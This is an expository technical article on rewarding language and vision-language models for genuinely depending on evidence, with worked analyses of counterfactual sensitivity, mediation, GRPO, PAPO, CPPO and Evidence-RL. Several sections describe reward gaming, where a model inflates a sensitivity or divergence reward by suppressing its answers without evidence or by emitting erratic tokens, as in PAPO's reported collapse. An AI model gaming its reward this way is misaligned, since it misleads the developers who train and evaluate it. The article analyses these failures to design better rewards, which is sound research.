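# Rewarding AI models for depending on evidence without prescribing how they reason

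## Rewarding answers for depending on evidence, whatever the route

A large language model is a neural network that writes an answer one piece of text (a token) at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next ones. In many uses, it receives evidence along with the question, such as passages from a search engine, a photograph, or a patient's laboratory values. The model also retains much information from training, which researchers call its prior or parametric knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the evidence. The model may instead have repeated what it learned in training (a prior-driven answer) or followed a shortcut, a cue that gives right answers on the training cases without justifying them, such as which date comes first on the page.

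After a first stage of training on large bodies of text, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes highly scored attempts more probable. For questions with checkable answers, the standard choice is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that can query a search engine, points out that this reward gives a correct answer the same credit whether the model recalled it from memory, based it on a retrieved document, or recalled it after a search it did not need. *CARE-3D* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, adds that useful evidence receives no reward when a later reasoning step spoils the answer.

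How often a model answers correctly without relying on the evidence depends on the model and the questions, and the rate can be low. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on items from Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, that it had answered correctly after searching. They replaced the fact in the documents that carried the answer. The model kept its old answer in 6.9 per cent of cases when they only prompted it to search, and in 4.9 per cent after they trained it with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for answering directly. Without documents, this model got only 14 per cent of the questions right. A version more than twice the size got 21 per cent right without documents, yet it kept its old answers slightly less often (6.1 and 4.6 per cent), so knowing more answers did not by itself make a model more likely to ignore the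 evidence.

The problem looks bigger with images. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a model trained on outcomes alone and attributed 67 per cent of them to misreading the image. They blame the training objective because it gives the model no incentive to ground its answers in the image. They may well be right, but the count does not establish this, since a model could misread images under any reward.

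One response is to reward a causal property of the answer. The reward might require that the answer change when the evidence changes, that the evidence influence the answer through a particular part of the text, or that the answer stay the same when only irrelevant material changes. Such a criterion is mechanism-agnostic because it tests how the answer responds to a deliberate change without prescribing the route, the internal process by which the model gets from input to answer. The alternative is to specify a reference mechanism, an explicit description of the steps the model should carry out, and train the model's internals to match it. That requires somebody to know the right steps, and nobody does for most questions people ask a language model.

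### A causal graph of an answer

A causal graph with five nodes makes these properties precise: the question, the evidence, the learned prior, the written reasoning (text that many models produce before answering) and the answer. Arrows run from the question, the evidence and the prior to the written reasoning, and from all four to the answer. The graph needs a direct arrow from evidence to answer because a model can attend to the passage again while it writes the answer, whatever its reasoning contains. In a search agent, the question and the prior also influence the evidence, because the model writes the search queries.

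In a prior-driven answer, the arrows out of the prior determine the answer. A shortcut such as "take the first date" uses the arrow from the evidence, as proper reading does, but responds to the wrong feature of the passage. The graph therefore separates reading from remembering much more clearly than it separates good uses of the passage from bad ones.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) give each variable determined within the model a structural equation, a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it. They compare the equation to an assignment statement in a program because it works in only one direction. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a value set from outside and leaves every other equation unchanged. In one of their examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes or if an arsonist lights a match. Setting lightning to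 zero reduces the equation for the fire to "fire if match".

Intervening on a language model's evidence means editing the passage and running the same model again on the same question. Medical researchers can rarely do the equivalent because, as Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, learning how an untreated patient would respond to treatment requires treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. A model can start afresh each time, and experimenters control every part of its computation. For these reasons, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, thinks intervention tests suit neural networks well, despite the faults he finds in such tests.

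Papers on language models often use "counterfactual" and "intervention" loosely, but a counterfactual is stricter. After an intervention, one draws fresh answers from the changed system. A counterfactual is the answer that the same random draw behind one of the model's actual answers would have produced with a different passage. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make this precise by splitting generation into a deterministic part and noise. The model computes a score for every token, adds an independent random number to each (from a Gumbel distribution), and picks the token with the highest sum. The counterfactual answer is the result of changing the passage while keeping random numbers that fit the original answer. The choice of noise is a modelling decision, because two systems can behave identically under every intervention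 and still give different counterfactuals. Scores that compare the probability of one fixed answer under two passages avoid this problem because they don't involve drawing that answer. Strictly speaking, then, what the training literature calls "counterfactual sensitivity" is sensitivity to interventions.

### Sensitivity, mediation and consistency

Write q for the question, E for the evidence, E′ for the evidence after somebody removes or alters it, and a for an answer. The counterfactual sensitivity of the answer is

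S = log p(a | q, E) − log p(a | q, E′)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer and log is the natural logarithm. If S is zero, the edit made no difference. If S is 0.69, the original evidence doubles the probability of the answer.

*CARE-3D* applies the formula almost unchanged. It replaces the evidence a tool returned with a fixed placeholder, scores the tokens of the known correct answer with and without the evidence before any reasoning, and maps the standardised difference to a reward between 0 and 1. *Dr. Free* (2026), which trains a model to propose practice questions for search agents, uses a stricter comparison. Its second term is the highest likelihood the answer reaches across several shortcut contexts, including one with no documents. A question earns credit only if the full chain of evidence makes the answer more likely than every shortcut context does.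 This accounts for both memory and shortcuts, but only for the shortcuts included in the comparison.

Cheng and colleagues use a yes-or-no version. They delete the retrieved documents just before the model commits to its answer, keep the question and the reasoning so far, and record whether the answer changes. If the reasoning has already copied out the crucial fact, the deletion may change nothing even though the fact came from the document. This made little difference in their data, where the yes-or-no result stayed the same in well over nine cases out of ten when they deleted the reasoning as well. They also concede that deletion may change an answer partly because the remaining text is unlike anything the model normally sees. A matched control addresses this by deleting irrelevant material of equal size, which measures the effect of the disturbance alone.

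Sensitivity measures how much the evidence matters. It does not show which way the influence travels, and for that one needs mediation, the share of one variable's effect on the answer that passes through another. Take the written reasoning as the variable in between. Let R(E) be the reasoning that the model writes with the original evidence, and R(E′) the reasoning that it writes after the edit. Let L(E, R) be the log probability of the answer given evidence E and reasoning R. An experimenter can paste reasoning from one run into the other, so all four combinations are available. Pearl's definitions, with L as the outcome, become:

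- total effect = L(E, R(E)) − L(E′, R(E′))
- natural direct effect = L(E, R(E′)) − L(E′, R(E′))
- natural indirect effect = L(E′, R(E)) − L(E′, R(E′))

Each effect is an average over many cases. For the direct effect, the model sees the true passage with the reasoning it would have written without that passage. For the indirect effect, it sees the altered passage with the reasoning that the true one produced. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter fixes the intermediate variable at a chosen value. This can differ from the natural direct effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin when untreated. If the experimenter fixes the aspirin at a normal dose, the treatment does have a direct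 effect.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, and that in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The sum can be much larger than the total. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.9 with the true passage and its reasoning, 0.05 with the altered passage and its reasoning, 0.6 with the true passage and the altered passage's reasoning, and 0.85 with the altered passage and the true passage's reasoning. The total effect is 2.89, but the direct effect is 2.48 and the indirect effect is 2.83, which add up to 5.32 because the passage and the reasoning can each produce most of the total effect alone.

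*Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) pairs the effects differently, so that they always add up to the total. The indirect effect becomes L(E, R(E)) − L(E, R(E′)), measured with the true passage in place. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the corresponding result for ratios of probabilities, where the total is the product of the two parts, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. In the invented case, the indirect effect is now 0.41. Reasoning accounts for 98 per cent of the total by one formula and 14 per cent by the other, so such a percentage means little unless the formula is given.

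Training on outcomes does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answers at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model with outcome rewards on 40 reasoning tasks and measured how far its answers depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. On 19 of the tasks, this dependence fell during training. The same definitions apply to a search agent one step earlier in the graph, where the search is the cause and its effect should pass through the retrieved context.

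Consistency under perturbation has two halves:

- answer(q, E after an irrelevant edit) = answer(q, E)
- answer(q, E after a relevant edit) = the answer that the edited evidence supports

The lower line is necessary because a model that ignores its evidence altogether satisfies the upper one perfectly. The lower line must also require the right change in the answer, not just any change. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an early version of a medical system that lacked this condition. One model, the Proposer, chose changes to the evidence about a patient, and another, the Solver, made a prediction from it. Training gave a reward whenever the Solver's prediction changed, so it rewarded both corrections and harmful reversals, and their effects on accuracy cancelled out. The stricter condition requires knowledge about the task, because somebody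 must decide which edits are relevant and what answer each one supports, but nobody has to specify how the model should reach that answer.

### How a score changes the model

Many of these methods pass their scores to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that grades a model's answers against one another. For each question the model produces a group of answers; Cheng and colleagues use five. Answer i receives a reward r(i), and the algorithm computes its advantage:

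A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a group of correct answers all get the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update, even if the model reached those answers in different ways.

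A score for dependence on evidence breaks the tie between equally correct answers. Suppose four correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and the two that depend on the passage get a bonus of 0.2. The mean is 1.1, the standard deviation is about 0.115, and the advantages are +0.87 and −0.87. A bonus of 0.02 would give practically the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. (Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for their reward.) So when all the answers in a group are correct, a bonus much smaller than the reward for correctness determines the whole direction of the update, and so do any flaws in it. A bonus that is identical for every answer in the group cancels out. In the experiments with *Search-G1*, the new score differed between answers in 47 to 49 per cent of the equally correct groups on Natural Questions, and in about 92 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA,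 whose questions combine several facts.

### Four models and a bridge

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the question is when the bridge opened. Four models each answer 1932 with probability 0.9. The reader finds the sentence and uses it. The year-picker gives the first year on the page. The rememberer learned the date in training and ignores the passage. The deferrer also learned the date in training, but follows the passage whenever there is one.

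An outcome reward treats them alike. We can edit the passage in three ways: remove it, change 1932 to 1941, or insert an earlier sentence with an irrelevant year, such as 1898, when a ferry company began service at the spot.

| Model | Passage removed | 1932 changed to 1941 | Earlier year inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 1932 falls to 0.05 | answers 1941 | answers 1932 |
| Year-picker | 1932 falls to 0.05 | answers 1941 | answers 1898 |
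| Rememberer | 1932 stays at 0.9 | answers 1932 | answers 1932 |
| Deferrer | 1932 stays at 0.9 | answers 1941 | answers 1932 |

When the edit is removal, the reader and the year-picker each have a sensitivity of log 0.9 − log 0.05 = 2.89, while the rememberer and the deferrer each have a sensitivity of zero. Rewarding this score would therefore favor the year-picker's useless method over the deferrer's sound one.

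Each edit excludes some routes but not others. Removal excludes the rememberer, but also the deferrer. The change to 1941 excludes only the rememberer. The inserted year excludes only the year-picker, and it does so because the edit's designer anticipated this shortcut. If the ferry company had appeared after the bridge, the year-picker would have passed. Together, the changed date and the inserted year leave only the reader and the deferrer of the four models. A fifth model that takes whichever year follows the word "opened" would also remain, because edits to the input cannot separate routes that respond to every edit in the same way.

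### Answers with two sufficient causes

The deferrer's failure under removal is an old problem in the theory of causation. Courts commonly use the but-for test, described in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. The removal test has the same form, with the passage as the act and the answer as the injury. It fails when a second cause would have been enough to produce the same result. Halpern and Pearl give the case of two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest. The forest still burns if only one match is removed, so by the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire.

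Mueller applies the problem to neural networks and separates two versions of it. In overdetermination, both causes act at once, like two rocks that hit a bottle together. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and the other would have produced it otherwise, as when one rock breaks the bottle just before the second would have. The deferrer is a case of preemption because the passage produces the answer, and memory would have produced it had the passage been missing. Researchers have found the same pattern inside models, where some components take over the function of another when an experimenter switches it off. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. He says that the effects of several causes on one output usually add up, so each can be measured.

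That reduces the problem for a graded score but doesn't remove it. If a model reads the passage and also partly remembers the date, its probability for the answer might fall from 0.9 to only 0.7 when the passage is removed. Its sensitivity is then 0.25, compared with 2.89 for a model that reads equally well but remembers nothing, so the first model scores lower because of what it already knows.

If training optimises the difference directly, it also rewards the model for doing worse without the passage. A deferrer that gives its answer a probability of 0.9 both with and without the passage can gain at most 0.11 by reading better, because a probability cannot exceed 1. It can gain 2.89 by letting the probability without the passage drop to 0.05. The model can therefore get nearly all the available reward by forgetting the date, or by withholding it when no passage is present. This is reward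 gaming, because the measured reward rises while the model reads no better than before.

Halpern and Pearl's own remedy is to look for dependence under a contingency. If the second match is kept unlit, the fire does depend on the first. A tester can't easily switch off one remembered date in a language model, but can ask about invented people or recent events, which the model can't answer from memory. The tester can also make the passage disagree with the model's memory, as the change from 1932 to 1941 does. Mueller similarly advises researchers working on model internals to inject a cause where it was absent as well as remove it where it was present. However, a test that replaces the date would fail a model that compares the passage with its memory and rejects an implausible date, even though many users would welcome that behavior.

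Cheng and colleagues instead first estimate whether the model needs the documents. Let b be the estimated probability that the current model can answer without them, and d the estimated dependence of its answer on them. A correct answer after a search earns 1 + λd(1 − b), minus a penalty if the model searched more than once. A correct answer without a search earns 1 + αb. The weights λ and α are fixed. For a question like the one about the bridge, b is near 1 for a model that can recall the date, so the bonus for dependence is close to zero and a direct answer earns the most.

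The factor (1 − b) seems to help. When it was removed from the search bonus, the smaller model's exact-match accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 0.368 to 0.347, and its searches per question rose from 2.81 to 3.12. The estimates come from small classifiers on the model's internal activations, which avoid the need to run the interventions on every answer. But training keeps changing those activations, so the classifiers need constant refitting. At the 150th checkpoint, a classifier for d that had never been refitted scored 0.589, where 0.5 is chance, while one refitted during training scored 0.878. Also, when b is near 1, the reward no longer penalises the deferrer, but it doesn't distinguish the deferrer from the rememberer either.

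## Comparing answers with intact and corrupted images: PAPO

Wang and colleagues built Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) to make models read images better. It is probably the simplest way to train for counterfactual sensitivity. The evidence is an image, I, which a program divides into patches 14 pixels square. The program blacks out each patch with a probability of 60 per cent to produce a corrupted image, I_mask. The model writes its reasoning and answer with the intact image, as in ordinary training. It then computes the probabilities of the same tokens with the corrupted image, and training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart.

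For a response o (the reasoning and the answer together) to a question q, the basic quantity is the ratio

r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the response. The logarithm of r is the sensitivity S, with the masked image as the altered evidence. *CARE-3D* computes S for the known correct answer, whereas PAPO computes it for whatever the model wrote, right or wrong.

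What training maximises is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. D(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. An exact value would require a sum over every response the model could write, so PAPO estimates it from the responses at hand with the expression

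r − log r − 1

which comes from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. The full objective, averaged over tokens and responses, is

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)A] − βD(π‖π_ref) + γD(π‖π_mask) − η₁H(π) − η₂H(π_mask)

The terms before γ are ordinary GRPO. A is the advantage, ρ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it, and π_ref is the reference copy of the model. PAPO adds the γ term, with γ usually set to 0.02. H is entropy, which is high when the model is uncertain about the next token. The two entropy terms fix a failure that appears later in training, and the smaller GRPO models are trained without them.

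The divergence is a separate term outside the reward, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't affect it, and γ directly sets its strength. It still provides a training signal when every response in a group is correct and the outcome reward contributes nothing. But it also applies to wrong responses, where it can make the model more dependent on an image it has misread.

### Gains and baselines

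Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) on 38,800 questions with answers. They tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and logic with diagrams, and averaged nine scores because they counted the vision-heavy part of one benchmark separately. They applied PAPO to both GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

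| Training method and model size | Average accuracy without PAPO (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 47.92 | 49.92 |
| GRPO, 7B | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without reference penalty, 3B | 50.18 | 53.15 |
| GRPO without reference penalty, 7B | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO, 3B | 52.40 | 55.24 |
| DAPO, 7B | 55.01 | 63.16 |
| DAPO with an entropy term, 7B | 62.27 | 63.16 |

The paper's headline figure of 17.5 per cent comes from its largest gain, from 55.01 to 63.16, which is mostly an artefact of the DAPO-7B baseline collapsing late in training. When Wang and colleagues added an entropy term to the baseline, it reached 62.27, which reduced PAPO's lead to 0.89 points. Even that lead may be overstated, because the entropy term delayed the baseline's collapse but did not prevent it.

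The GRPO-7B gain of 2.88 points has a similar weakness. Removing the reference penalty alone brings the baseline to 61.30, and adding PAPO then gives only another 0.17 points. The evidence for PAPO is stronger with the 3B model, where it adds about 3 points once the penalty is removed, though this PAPO run also used the entropy terms and its baseline did not.

About 61 per cent of the GRPO-7B gain in the average score comes from one benchmark, counting objects in pictures, where accuracy rose from 73.94 to 89.81. The other eight scores rose by about 1.3 points on average. One would expect a method that improves the reading of images to help most with counting, because the question alone gives no clue to the number, but the overall average makes the benefit look more widespread than it was.

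Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis of wrong answers that had motivated the method, and found 30.5 per cent fewer perception errors with PAPO. They then examined the PAPO model's responses to 60 cases in which the GRPO model had misread the image. The PAPO model answered 41 per cent correctly, misread the image in 24 per cent, and made other errors in 25 per cent. This follow-up had no control for chance: both models draw their responses at random, so the GRPO model would presumably have corrected some of its own errors on a second attempt.

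Masking random patches worked better than masking the salient objects, which Wang and colleagues located with a separate vision model, DINOv2. The reason is unclear. They suggest that covering whole objects teaches the model to attend to all objects indiscriminately, but in an appendix they suggest almost the opposite, that it concentrates attention on a central region. The attention patterns they measured barely differ between the two kinds of mask. Blacking out 60 to 80 per cent of the patches worked best. With the whole image black, the 3B model's average was 48.51, only a little above GRPO, perhaps because such a mask rewards the model for responding to the presence of an image, whatever the image contains.

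### A target with no upper limit

All of these benchmarks use intact images, so they don't measure how the model's behavior on masked images has changed. The objective can go wrong there because a model trained with PAPO can raise the divergence by making its response less probable with the masked image, just as the deferrer in the bridge example could raise its sensitivity by forgetting the date.

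Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with the intact image and 0.05 with the masked one. It can improve its reading of the image until the first probability is 1, or leave its reading unchanged and cut the second probability to 0.0005. For each case, the table gives the log ratio and two estimates of the divergence, one using Schulman's ratio and one using the ratio that Wang and colleagues print.

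| Probability with intact image | Probability with masked image | log r | Estimate, Schulman's ratio | Estimate, printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 1.95 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.05 | 16.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0005 | 7.50 | 6.50 | 1,791.5 |

Reading the intact image perfectly adds only 0.11 to the log ratio. Cutting the answer's probability under the masked image a hundredfold adds 4.6, about 44 times as much, and the model could make the same cut again for another 4.6. A model that did this would learn to give confident but unhelpful answers whenever an image contains black squares.

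The last two columns differ because r − log r − 1 estimates the KL divergence only if the ratio r has the sampling distribution in its denominator. PAPO samples its responses with the intact image, but its printed ratio has the intact-image probability in the numerator. According to PyTorch's documentation of the same estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, samples from any distribution other than the one in the denominator still give a nonnegative divergence, but not a KL divergence. If the training code follows the printed formula, it creates a far stronger incentive to lower the masked probability than the KL divergence would.

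The reference penalty offers little protection, since it compares the model with an earlier version of itself on the intact image. One experiment gives indirect evidence on whether models learn to withhold answers. Wang and colleagues gave their models text-only exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each paired with an image of pure noise. A model that had learned to withhold answers whenever the image was uninformative should do badly on this test. The 3B model scored 40.74 per cent after PAPO and 39.34 after GRPO, while the 7B model scored 50.55 after PAPO and 50.76 after GRPO. These results are mildly reassuring, but noise doesn't look like the black patches used in training, and a model could have learned to react only to the patches.

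### Collapse and the entropy terms

Wang and colleagues did observe a much more conspicuous failure. With γ at 0.02 and no entropy terms, the 7B model began to write irrelevant words and numbers in the middle of its reasoning. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each response addressed its question on a scale from 0 to 10, and the collapsed model's average rating was about 18 per cent lower than the GRPO model's. The divergence also varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token. They believe the model had learned to exploit the divergence by producing highly unpredictable text.

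This is compatible with the formula. The divergence is large wherever the model, given the intact image, produces a token that would be very unlikely given the masked image. An odd token may meet that condition as well as a correctly read number does, and PAPO scores every token the same way.

There were several warning signs. The training reward fell, and more tokens reached the upper clipping limit, which means that the updates would have changed the model faster than the rule allows. Entropy rose with both the intact and the masked image. What the paper calls the perception loss also dropped sharply. This probably means that the divergence was rising, since a loss normally has the opposite sign to the quantity being maximised. The paper instead describes the drop as a fall in the divergence, which would be strange in a model that is exploiting it.

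Collapse was more likely with larger models, a higher weight γ and completely blacked-out images. At a γ of 0.04, the 3B model's average fell to 34.38, compared with 47.92 for plain GRPO, and adding entropy terms did not prevent the collapse. Without the reference penalty, even a γ of 0.02 caused collapse.

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to stop the 7B model from collapsing. A stronger reference penalty prevented the collapse and gave an average of 60.42. Penalising entropy with the intact image also prevented it and gave 61.12. Penalising entropy with the masked image only delayed it. Penalising both entropies, which they call the Double Entropy Loss, gave the best average, 61.66, as shown in the results table.

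The entropy terms need a large enough weight to prevent collapse. Weights of 0.03 and 0.05 were enough, but at 0.01 the 7B model still collapsed late in training. The final average alone would not have revealed the collapse, because it was 59.35, higher than GRPO's 58.78. The 0.01 run had the highest counting score in that comparison, 92.50, but did worse than GRPO on seven of the other eight scores.

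Whether the repair also stops the quieter kind of gaming depends on which ratio the code uses. The masked-image entropy is computed from tokens the model wrote with the intact image, so lowering that entropy means making those tokens more probable under the mask. (The paper omits the minus sign that an entropy needs.) With Schulman's ratio, the objective gains at most γ (0.02) and loses η₂ (0.05) for each unit the masked log probability falls, so lowering that probability reduces the objective. With the printed ratio, the gain is 0.02(r − 1), which exceeds 0.05 once r is above 3.5, and the incentive keeps growing as the masked probability falls further.

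Some later methods change the divergence term itself. *CFPO* (2026) penalises a model when its output is the same with and without the visual evidence. It reports better results than PAPO, but the problem remains because it still maximises a divergence and sets no point at which the difference is large enough. For questions about video, *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) treats the probabilities from the perturbed video as fixed numbers during each update. Training then no longer rewards lowering them directly, though they may still change because the same parameters produce the probabilities for both the original and perturbed videos. *ProSR* (2026) applies a penalty with a fixed maximum, and only when the model gives the same final answer with the original image and a blank one, so there is no further gain once the answers differ.

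### CPPO: adding a harmless change

Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization (*CPPO*; Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) compares the intact image with two altered ones. The first removes information, either by masking 80 per cent of the patches or by cropping to 30 per cent of the picture. The second has a change that should preserve the information, such as a slight rotation, a mild blur or a shift in color. The model's token probabilities should change with the first image and stay the same with the second. This covers much of the two-sided consistency condition, but it doesn't specify what the changed answer should be.

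Let d₋ be the KL divergence between the model's distributions with the intact image and with the information-removing one, and d₊ the same for the information-preserving one. The loss, a standard contrastive loss called InfoNCE, simplifies to

loss = log(1 + exp((d₊ − d₋)/τ))

with τ set to 0.1. A model that reacts equally to both changes has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If d₋ exceeds d₊ by 0.5, the loss is only 0.007, and it can never fall below zero.

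A token might have two possible values, one of which has a probability of 0.9 with both the intact image and the slightly rotated one. If removing information from the image lowers this probability to 0.05, the loss is already practically zero, and lowering it further to 0.0005 reduces the loss by less than a billionth. CPPO therefore removes the incentive for endless exaggeration, but not the incentive to forget. A model that knows the token without the image can still get about 99 per cent of the available reduction in loss by letting the probability it gives without that information fall from 0.9 to about 0.43.

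The second image also prevents a model from earning reward by becoming erratic whenever the picture looks unusual, which PAPO would allow, because a model that is as disturbed by a ten-degree rotation as by a mask earns nothing. However, a model can still pass by learning to recognise masks and tight crops and becoming uncertain only when it sees them.

Rezaei and colleagues checked their alterations on the untrained 7B model. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 42.1 per cent with the original images, between 40.7 and 41.4 with the harmless changes, and about 27 with the destructive ones. The harmless changes barely lowered average accuracy, but they may still make some questions harder to answer. One example in the paper involves subtracting the brown cubes and gray cylinders, and the color changes can cut saturation to a fifth, which could make brown hard to tell from gray. The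 destructive changes left well over half of the original accuracy intact. Some of the remaining correct answers must have been guesses, but in other cases the question or the remaining fragment of the image was probably enough, so there was no good reason for the answer to change.

### Which tokens should depend on the image

PAPO applies its divergence to every token. *PRPO* (2026) argues that this dilutes the effect on the few tokens that carry visual information, because most tokens are ordinary language. Rezaei and colleagues add that pushing the other tokens to depend on the image can damage reasoning. For example, "The base is 10 cm" should depend on the picture, but the fact that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees should not. Their method measures how much each token's entropy rises when the image loses information, and applies the contrastive loss only to the half of tokens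 with the largest rises.

The paper offers a proof that this rise in entropy indicates dependence on the image. But the proof assumes that tokens whose entropy rises share more information with the intact image than with the corrupted one, which is most of what needs proving. The measure can also miss some kinds of dependence. If a model reads "5" from the intact image and confidently answers "4" when the image is masked, its answer changes completely but the entropy hardly changes. This may happen when the model falls back on its priors.

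CPPO also applies its contrastive loss only to responses with a positive advantage so that, unlike PAPO, it cannot strengthen the model's reliance on a misread image in a wrong answer. However, this loss disappears when all the responses in a group are correct, whereas PAPO in its GRPO form can still act on such a group.

The experiments suggest that these restrictions matter more than the second image. Rezaei and colleagues trained the 3B model on about 2,100 geometry problems and tested it on four other benchmarks:

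| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.7 |
| Contrastive loss on all tokens | 35.0 |
| Contrastive loss on selected tokens | 36.6 |
| Selected tokens, better-than-average responses only | 38.6 |

The contrastive loss alone added 0.3 points, and the two restrictions added 3.6. Accuracy was also sensitive to the share of tokens selected, falling to 31.6, below GRPO's, with only 5 per cent of the tokens.

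In the main comparison, which used the full training set and seven benchmarks, the 3B model averaged 37.8 per cent with GRPO, 38.1 with PAPO and 40.0 with CPPO. For the 7B model, Rezaei and colleagues report averages of 46.7, 46.8 and 48.2, but the seven scores they list for PAPO-7B average 45.9, slightly below GRPO. They attribute CPPO's lead over PAPO to the contrastive loss on perception tokens. The comparison can't establish that, because the methods also differ in how much of the image they hide and which responses they train on, and the experiment didn't test PAPO's divergence with CPPO's restrictions.

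Extra computation doesn't seem to explain CPPO's gain over GRPO. CPPO took 39 per cent longer to train than GRPO at the 3B size, but GRPO averaged 39.5 on four benchmarks when its training time was doubled, compared with CPPO's 40.5.

Neither method tests whether the model depends on the right part of the picture. A mask that hides most of an image removes the relevant angle or number along with much else, and a slight rotation disturbs the model far less than the mask does. Testing this needs a matched control, which *Evidence-RL* (2026) adds.

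## Testing one image region against matched regions: Evidence-RL

PAPO trains a model to depend on the image as a whole. *Evidence-RL* tests whether an answer depends on one region more than on other regions of the same size. Its reward comes from a procedure called Counterfactual Evidence Disentanglement (CED), which masks the region likely to hold the evidence, masks several others in turn, and compares the effects. The other regions serve as matched controls, so an answer that suffers equally wherever the mask falls gets no credit for using the evidence. (The same need for a control arises with text, as when CIPO hides retrieved passages from a search agent.)

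### From a masked region to a reward

CED starts with an evidence box, which surrounds an object that probably matters to the question. The training images come from COCO, a public collection in which people have marked the objects. CED then draws three random boxes of the same area that barely overlap the evidence box.

The model represents an image as a grid of visual tokens, which are vectors that each describe a small patch. To mask a box, CED replaces the tokens inside it with the average of the tokens around it. This removes what was specific to the region but leaves something that resembles an ordinary part of an image. The drop in the log-likelihood of a response y when region Ω is masked is

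s(Ω) = log π(y | I, q) − log π(y | I with Ω masked, q)

which is the sensitivity S again, with one masked region as the altered evidence. The margin compares the evidence box with the controls:

m = tanh[(s(evidence box) − mean of s(controls)) / (standard deviation of s(controls) + ε)]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Finally, the reward multiplies the correctness score, R_ans, by a gate g that depends on the margin:

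R = R_ans · g(m) + 0.1m, where g(m) = ½[1 + tanh(m/0.2)]

The gate is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.88 when it is 0.2, and 0.12 when it is −0.2. GRPO then compares the rewards of 32 responses to the same question. In one example from the paper, two responses correctly answer that a car has four wheels. One relies on the assumption that a sedan has two in front and two behind, while the other counts one in front, two behind and a spare. The first has a gate of 0.18 and a reward of 0.11, while the second has a gate of 1.00 and a reward of 0.78.

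This reward avoids some of PAPO's problems. The gate reaches 0.99 when the drop for the evidence box exceeds the average control by only 0.50 standard deviations, so a larger drop earns almost no extra reward. The margin also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the drops. If ε is negligible, a drop of 1.2 against controls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives the same margin as a drop of 0.012 against controls of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. A model that can partly predict the answer without the image can therefore still earn the full reward, provided that what the image adds comes from the evidence box. Because CED uses the margin only to rank responses, its updates, unlike PAPO's, do not directly lower the probability of an answer under the mask.

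However, three controls are very few for estimating a standard deviation. Suppose an answer depends no more on the evidence box than on the controls, and the four measured drops vary like independent draws from one bell curve. The gate then falls below 0.1 or rises above 0.9 more than 80 per cent of the time, so a correct answer usually earns almost all or almost none of the reward by chance. Much of this noise should average out over thousands of responses, but the reward for any single response is unreliable.

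A wrong answer can earn more than a correct one, although the paper maintains that correctness remains the dominant influence on training. For example, a correct answer (R_ans = 1) with a margin of −0.3 earns about 0.02, while a wrong answer (R_ans = 0) with a margin of 0.3 earns 0.03.

### Checks on the margin

The margin depends on the box covering the right object. When *Evidence-RL* replaced the evidence box with a box around a random object, the average margin over seven kinds of task fell from 0.268 to 0.015. In a separate test on a model that had not yet had this training, the signal was 1.534 for the evidence box, 0.566 for a random region and 0.319 for an object of the wrong category. Blanking the whole image also removed the effect. On counting questions, the share of cases in which the evidence box mattered more than the controls fell from 63.4 per cent to 40.4 per cent when the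 image was blank.

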